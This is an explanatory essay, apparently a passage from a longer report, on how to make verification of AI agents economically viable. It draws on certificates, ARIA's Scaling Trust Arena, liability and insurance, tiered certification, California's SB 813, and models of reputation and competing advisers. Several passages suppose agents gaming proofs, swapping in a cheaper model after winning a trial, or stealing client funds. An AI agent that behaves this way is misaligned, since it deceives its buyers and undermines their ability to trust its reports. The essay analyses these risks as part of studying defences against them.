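Agent sellers with the most to hide may likewise be the most eager to buy a credential that is easy to get, so high uptake can be a bad sign. The comparison is limited, because most sites with the seal were trustworthy and Edelman did not measure whether the seal brought in customers. The seal also covered privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor tested for spam and malicious software, so a site could deserve the seal and still fail the test.

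### Encrypted connections that became the default

Encrypted web connections spread much further than privacy seals. To offer one, a site needs a certificate showing that it controls its web address. Most certificates used to cost money, and someone had to install and renew them. In December 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free to the public and automated most of the work. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began to warn users about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card details, and from July 2018 it marked every unencrypted site "Not secure". Let's Encrypt reported that the share of page loads using encryption rose from 58 per cent in June 2017 to 81 per cent in February 2020.

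Browsers checked websites' certificates automatically, and a site without one looked worse than its rivals. Visitors did not have to understand certificates, compare them or pay more for a site that had one. A buyer's agent could similarly check each seller's signed records and warn the buyer when a seller had none.

Free certificates and the warnings overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase each caused. A few companies controlled most browsers, so their decisions reached almost every site. Perhaps no one has comparable influence over the market for agents.

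Certificates also didn't show that a site was honest. According to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, about three-quarters of phishing sites, which impersonate other organisations to steal personal details, used encryption by the end of 2019. Certificates still protected data on its way to a site, but users could learn little from them about who was receiving it. Proof of which model ran could become just as common among agents without helping buyers tell careful sellers from careless ones.

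### The planned tests

The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body, is preparing a test with working agents. Its *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust* (2026) argues that cryptography and secure hardware could let agents make deals with a wider range of strangers. ARIA considers secure hardware practical now for low-stakes deals, but expects cryptography to suit mainly lightweight uses and high-stakes deals that can bear a large overhead. The programme has a budget of nearly £50 million, and one success criterion is that market demand has begun to drive improvements in the tools.

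Its main test is the Scaling Trust Arena, which ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes as a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines, and sell real products and services. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. ARIA had hoped to open the Arena in 2026, but its programme page now gives early 2027.

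The attacking teams would fill a gap in the evidence, because sellers in most of the simulated markets could cheat only in ways the designers had allowed for. A team that earns money by breaking another agent's security has a reason to look for weaknesses nobody expected, including ways to get a valid proof without doing careful work.

Whether the Arena can show that buyers prefer verified agents depends on how it scores the agents. Under ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March, the Arena would judge agents on how well they complete tasks and follow security rules, with cost as a secondary measure. The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter, shared among the challenges, and £1 million a season. Under these scoring rules, an agent could win by spending heavily on proofs that no customer would pay for. The Arena also would not try to equalise teams' computing budgets under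 the proposal, so a verified agent might win simply because its team could afford more computing.

Sales to real customers would be better evidence, if ARIA records them separately from the prizes. The clearest comparison would be between two versions of the same agent, one with proofs and one without, each priced to reflect its running costs. ARIA could then see which version won more business and whether its customers were better off.

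The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, is studying a narrower question. Its *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* sets out the hypothesis that agents can use cryptographic proofs to reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not. In its example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent claims that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially sound, but the records that would prove this are confidential. Human auditors could inspect them, but CCTI considers this too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

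Suppose the order is worth £50,000 to the manufacturer if the claims are true and would cost it £80,000 if they are false. (These figures are invented.) If the manufacturer thinks the claims are equally likely to be true or false, it expects to lose £15,000 and refuses. If a proof makes it 95 per cent sure that they are true, it expects to gain £43,500. The two companies could then make a deal they otherwise wouldn't have made, and even an expensive proof could pay for itself.

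This would be a different kind of success from winning customers away from a cheaper rival. To show that the proof made the difference, researchers would also need to test other ways of reassuring the manufacturer, such as a deposit or a small trial order. The proof would also have to start from accurate records. A supplier can prove that it calculated its carbon footprint correctly from its meter readings, but the proof is of little use if someone entered the wrong readings. CCTI therefore also plans to develop attestations that tie data to its source.

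## What would make verification survive competition?

A supplier has a good reason to pay for proof when a manufacturer would otherwise refuse the deal, but most buyers of agents will go ahead without it. By the break-even rule, a buyer with a φ of 0.4 turns down a 30-cent proof that would prevent 60 cents of harm, and a seller that pays for the proof anyway loses money or the sale. Laws, insurers and platforms can change that calculation. In some markets, reputation or competition can partly substitute for proof.

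### Why private demand falls short

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu explain the shortfall as a race between two costs. The cost of having an agent do a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of having an expert check the result is

cost of checking = expert's wage × delay before the outcome is known ÷ stock of human experience

A programmer may find out within minutes whether a line of code works, but an error in a contract summary can stay hidden until a claim arrives, so the summary costs far more to check under the formula. A deployer, a firm that uses agents, has a task checked only if the cost is within its budget. Because the formula does not include computing power, adding more of it increases the work agents do but not the amount people can afford to check.

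Experience may also shrink, because people gain it by doing the routine work that agents take over. In the model, if people do half as much of this work and nothing replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

Deployers also have too little reason to check. Each one pays the full cost of its own checking, but some of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people, and its competitors can use the tools and knowledge it produces. Catalini and colleagues express this as a first-order condition, which describes the point where a deployer stops adding effort. With φ as the deployer's share of the harm, it is

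κ′(v) = φ × (1 − τ) × L × ∂s/∂V

The left side is the cost of one more unit of checking when the deployer already does v units. On the right, L is the amount of work agents do, 1 − τ measures how far they have drifted from what people intended, and the last term is the extra share of work that gets checked when total effort across the economy, V, rises by one unit. The product of these three terms is the harm that one more unit of checking prevents, and the deployer counts only a fraction φ of that harm.

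Suppose each extra hour of checking prevents $100 of harm, and the first hour costs $10, the second $20, and so on. Ten hours would be best for society, since the tenth hour costs as much as the harm it prevents. A deployer with a φ of 0.4 stops after four hours, and one with a φ of zero does no checking.

The shortage follows from the condition whenever φ is below 1, but the condition is harder to justify. The model has infinitely many deployers, each too small to affect V, so a deployer would gain nothing by adding to V even if it paid for all the harm its agents did. Full liability would make deployers care about harm to others, but not about how their checking helps competitors. This is a separate reason to fund shared tools publicly, which Catalini, Hui and Wu also recommend.

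The race between the two costs is also partly an assumption. The model lets AI check AI at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but it adds a large penalty because similar AI systems may share blind spots. Whether these checks save money depends heavily on the size of that penalty. In the running example, a 30-cent check that shared most of the agent's blind spots and prevented only a quarter of failures would cost more than it saved. The penalty should matter less for cryptographic proofs and formal checks, which don't rely on a second AI's judgement, though they verify narrower claims.

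### The claimed premium for provenance

Catalini, Hui and Wu also argue that sellers with evidence can charge more. Provenance is a record of where an output came from, such as which model and data produced it and who approved it. They write π = 1 for an output with a credible record and π = 0 for one without, and claim that the prices satisfy

P(π = 1) > P(π = 0)

Their reason is that a record makes checking cheaper and reduces the buyer's expected losses. But they assert the inequality without deriving it from a model of buyers and sellers. They describe this part of the paper as a sketch and say the full treatment will follow in a later version.

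Even if the premium exists, it may be too small to cover the cost of the proof. A buyer with a φ of 0.4 would pay 24 cents extra, but the proof costs 30 cents.

The premium depends on φ, just as the shortage does. As φ falls towards zero, deployers stop checking and stop paying for evidence. A market in which nobody bears the harm would therefore have the worst shortage of checking and no premium. The shortage and the premium can coexist if φ is somewhere in between, or if it varies between deployers, with hospitals paying for records that hobbyists ignore.

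*Some Simple Economics of AGI* counts checking an output and checking its origin as parts of one cost, then argues that cryptographic records bring tasks within budget by making the second part cheap. This works only if the first part already fits the budget. A firm might be willing to spend up to $5 on checking a contract summary. If a lawyer's reading costs $6 and establishing which model and file the agent used costs $3, a record that eliminates the $3 still leaves the firm over budget. If the lawyer's reading cost $4, the same record would reduce the total from $7 to $4, which the firm could afford. The premium is therefore most plausible where buyers can easily judge the output but can't easily establish where it came from.

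### Checking only the risky tasks

Expensive verification adds much less to a seller's total bill when the seller verifies only the tasks that need it. If a check makes a task 100 times as expensive but only one task in 1,000 needs it, the bill rises by about 10 per cent. Critics of expensive verification usually assume that a seller verifies every task.

In the running example, every failure costs $40. If a failure instead cost $4,000 on one task in 100 and nothing on the rest, the same 2 per cent failure rate would still produce an average loss of 80 cents a task. Preventing three-quarters of failures would again save an average of 60 cents, of which a buyer with a φ of 0.4 counts 24 cents. But the buyer would now need to check only the risky task. Even at $15, 50 times the price of the original 30-cent proof, that check would average 15 cents a task. The buyer that turned down the original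 proof would therefore gain an average of 9 cents a task from verification.

This works only if the buyer can recognise the risky task in advance. Otherwise it would have to check every task, at $15 each. Even a buyer that spots every risky task would use up the whole 9 cents if it also checked one safe task in 165 by mistake.

Some risks are easy to recognise from the type of action. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it, making a trade or deleting a database is not. Firms can also arrange their work so that few actions are dangerous. Many already let only a few employees use the company bank account, and they could restrict agents the same way. Contract review is harder to divide up because the firm knows which contracts are worth the most, but not which routine-looking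 clause the agent will misread.

Selective checking also doesn't reduce fixed costs. If the seller spread the $8,000 setup for the $12 review over only the 100 riskiest contracts, it would come to $80 a contract. At these prices the agent's main competitor may be a person. Tomašev and colleagues note that close monitoring can make a human cheaper than an agent for high-consequence work.

### Liability and insurance

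Liability raises φ by making the people who sell or use an agent pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. Catalini and colleagues also give a condition for this. A firm chooses how much to spend on checking its own agents and pays ℓ for each unit of harm from unverified work. It spends until the last dollar saves exactly a dollar of liability, so it checks more when ℓ is higher. It also checks more if it uses more agents, and less if its agents are better aligned. This result is better justified than the earlier condition because the firm's spending reduces its own losses.

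Liability is less effective when a seller cannot pay. In the running example, making the seller responsible for the 60 per cent of losses that the buyer ignores gives the verified agent a 30-cent advantage. If the seller has an even chance of closing before a claim arrives, it expects to pay for only half of those losses, and the advantage falls to 12 cents. A company with $1 million in assets also has little reason to treat a possible $10 million loss as worse than a $1 million one.

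An insurer can pay large or late claims, but liability insurance supports verification only when the premium depends on whether the agent is verified. If the insurer charges for expected losses and can tell the two agents apart, its premium is 80 cents for the unverified agent and 20 cents for the verified one. With insurance, their tasks then cost $1.80 and $1.50 respectively. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and half of its customers are verified, it charges everyone 50 cents. The unverified task then costs $1.50 and the verified one $1.80, so buyers have a reason to choose the worse agent.

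An insurer may be a better judge of proofs than most buyers. It can hire specialists and spread their cost over thousands of policies, and buyers need only compare prices. Catalini and colleagues expect sellers to compete eventually on the guarantees they offer, much as sellers did with deposits in Lei and colleagues' warrant experiment. Catalini and colleagues also expect the best experts to gather in a few companies with enough money to guarantee the results. Those companies could then charge high prices, leaving the rest of the market with little assurance.

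### Mandatory minimum checks

Tomašev and colleagues fear that safety will become a luxury good, and they propose minimum checks for everyone. A minimum would remove the main competitive problem, because a seller would not lose customers by paying for a check that its rivals must also pay for.

If the law banned the unverified agent in the running example, the cost to a buyer with a φ of 0.4 would rise from $1.32 to $1.38 a task, but the full cost, including harm to others, would fall from $1.80 to $1.50. Some buyers would drop out, such as one who values the task at only $1.35. Society would gain from that too, because the full cost of using the unverified agent, $1.80, exceeded the task's value to that buyer.

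A single minimum check for every task would be wasteful. The average x402 payment on Base was 5.5 cents, and a compulsory 30-cent check would end trades in which the buyer risks only a few cents. The minimum has to rise with the stakes, so the regulator, like a buyer, faces the difficulty of identifying risky tasks. Some work also can't be judged by a fixed test. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where success depends on the customer's taste.

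The rule could also make the review itself a luxury, because setup costs are hardest for small sellers to afford. If those sellers close and prices rise, customers who used to buy the $8 review may go without one. If the law names a particular record, sellers have a reason to run the weakest program that produces it.

Cheap public tools would ease the first of these problems, as free certificates did for encrypted websites. They would also supply the shared knowledge that liability gives no one an incentive to produce. Open models may help in the same way. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that when a model's weights are public, outside researchers can test the developer's claims, and wider use exposes more failures. They regard the net effect as an empirical question, because open weights also make deliberate misuse easier.

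### Access that depends on certified robustness

A platform can reward verification by reserving its riskier jobs for agents that have passed certain tests. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) sets out such a scheme. One test measures whether an agent follows its instructions when given more or less text to work from. Another checks whether it accepts invented facts. A third puts it under pressure in a series of ethical dilemmas. The agent's weakest result decides its tier, and so how risky a job it can take.

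Each tier has a spending limit. Agents at the bottom do small, pre-approved tasks, while those at the top may hire other agents and modify themselves. An agent can pass work only to agents that have the tier the job requires, and it remains liable for their mistakes. Any change to an agent's model weights cancels its certificate.

Certified scores also shrink over time, in proportion to e^(−λt). If the middle tier requires 0.70 on every test and λ is 1 per cent a month, an agent that scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.72 must retake the tests in the third month, when its weakest score falls below 0.70. Baxi describes this decay as slow at first and faster later, but exponential decay is fastest at first and then slows. The platform also audits agents at random, more often at higher tiers.

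Baxi proves that an agent's exposure can never exceed the limit for its tier. This follows almost directly from the rules, since the platform enforces the limit. Exposure here means the total of the penalties in the agent's contracts, not the harm it could do, so an agent facing a $100 penalty might still cause a $4,000 loss.

The scheme's main attraction is that no buyer has to ask for proof. If a certificate costs $5,000 a year and gives a seller access to 400 extra jobs at $20 profit each, the seller gains $3,000 even if its customers ignore the certificate. Baxi argues that sellers will therefore profit more from making agents robust than from improving capability alone, assuming there is demand for work at every tier. The scheme also requires that buyers have no alternative, because those with a low φ would move to a rival platform that offered the same jobs without tests at a lower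 price.

The tests must also predict good conduct in real work, and there is little evidence that they do. Baxi reports almost no correlation (0.083) between a model's size and how well it resists invented facts, but with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. In the ethical dilemmas, an agent scores zero unless it changes its position or becomes clearly less confident, which could penalise one that was right to stand firm. The scheme also admits only tasks whose results a machine can check, so it would exclude checking whether a contract summary names the right party.

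### Accredited verifiers and who pays them

If buyers cannot judge a certificate, they need a reason to trust whoever issued it. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is an attempt to provide one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how it will choose, suspend and remove "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

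The law does not require any company to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the wider auditing profession. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that it requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers. Those audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so passing one would not show that an agent reads indemnification clauses correctly.

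California has therefore done more to increase the supply of trusted verifiers than the demand for them. In July, Illinois passed a law that requires major developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). This creates immediate demand from those developers, but not from the many smaller companies that sell agents built on their models.

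Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given sellers more reason to seek certification. A draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when the harm occurred, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case. The dropped presumption would also have reduced φ for certified developers, giving them less reason to go beyond what the certifier required.

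The June version also included two standards, one for minimum compliance and one for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. A mark for the higher standard could have helped buyers see which sellers were best. The final law accredits verifiers but creates no such grade for products, and the agency must state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system.

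GovBuddy's text allows the company under assessment to pay the verifier reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The verifier must also be independent of the company's control and manage its conflicts of interest. These terms rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but the verifier may still hope for repeat business. A verifier that makes $30,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years has $150,000 at stake in each report. The state could weaken this incentive by assigning verifiers to companies or limiting how long they keep a client, but the law requires neither.

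The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Anthropic has called for evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. That wording leaves open whether an evaluator may accept a fee from the developer. If developers don't pay, someone else must, and even METR relied on free credits from OpenAI for its audit.

OpenAI supported both California laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that separate state rules would conflict with national and international standards that are still developing. A seller that had to pass a different audit in every state would face a higher k without giving its customers much more information.

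### Reputation when identities are cheap to replace

A seller with a good name to protect may not need a proof. But reputation deters cheating only if starting again is expensive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can work honestly, or cheat once and return with a damaged reputation or a new name. It stays honest if

income lost by starting again + cost of a new start + any forfeited deposit ≥ gain from cheating once

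Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of its clients' money and earns $200 a week. If it stole $6,000 and then took 20 weeks to rebuild its business at a steady pace, it would lose about $2,000 of income. After paying $50 for a new identity, it would still be nearly $4,000 ahead. Rebuilding would have to take about 60 weeks for honesty to be the better choice.

A better reputation does not necessarily solve this, because it brings in more business to steal from. If this agent's business doubles, so do the amount it can steal and the income it would lose. Gatta and colleagues distinguish how good an agent's ratings are from how much evidence supports them. A long record is a stronger safeguard if customers insist on one, because it takes longer to replace.

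A deposit of $4,000 would deter this agent. If it borrows the money at 10 per cent a year, the deposit costs about $8 a week, or 4 per cent of its income. Gatta and colleagues caution that deposits make honest work more expensive and can change how much effort an honest agent makes. Another option is to prove that the agent belongs to a registered company. Its future ratings would then be more useful, because a company cannot abandon its name so easily.

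Reputation also works only if customers notice bad work. These clients would soon notice their money was missing, but the firm with the wrong contract summary might keep giving its agent five stars.

### Competition among imperfect advisers

Buyers might also do without proof by playing sellers off against one another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's aims. Their main condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own:

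w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c ≈ u

Here u is the value of an outcome to the user, each U is its value to one adviser, no weight w is negative, and c is a constant.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. With two companies, each system's score rises if the patient recovers, but it also gains 10 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and loses 10 if the doctor prescribes the rival's. Averaging the two scores cancels these biases and leaves only the patient's recovery. If both systems gained points whenever the doctor prescribed any drug, no weighted average would remove the bias.

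Collina and colleagues prove three results about what the user can achieve when the condition holds and every adviser has chosen its best strategy. The first is about a user who consults all the advisers and understands how each one behaves. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead this user to the best decision, the competing advisers can too. The second is about a less calculating user, who truthfully reports what they currently expect from each option and usually, but not always, picks the best. This user does nearly as well as with a perfect adviser, if that adviser could have taught them roughly what each option is worth.

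The third result is closest to an ordinary purchase. The user tests every adviser, then uses only the one that performs best on average. Competition for the user's business then makes the winner nearly as useful as a perfectly aligned adviser. This result requires no further assumptions about what the user and the advisers know.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether the main condition is realistic. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for a person's values, and then under up to 100 reworded versions. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any single version did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls. This shows that a good combination can exist, but the researchers found the weights using the preferences they were trying to match. In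 separate simulations of competing advisers, the user did at least as well as the theory predicted.

Competition is a poor way to prevent careless work, because every seller of contract reviews saves money by using less computing, so their interests don't cancel as the drug companies' do. The model also covers only what advisers tell the user, not how hard they work. Consulting several agents is also more expensive, since three $8 reviews cost twice as much as one $12 review with a signed record.

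Choosing a single adviser after a trial avoids that expense, but the user must be able to measure how well each one performs. To do this, the firm would need contracts that its lawyers have already read. Collina and colleagues also assume that sellers commit to one way of behaving before the trial begins. A real seller could win the trial with a careful model and then switch to a cheaper one. Proof of which model ran would help to prevent this.
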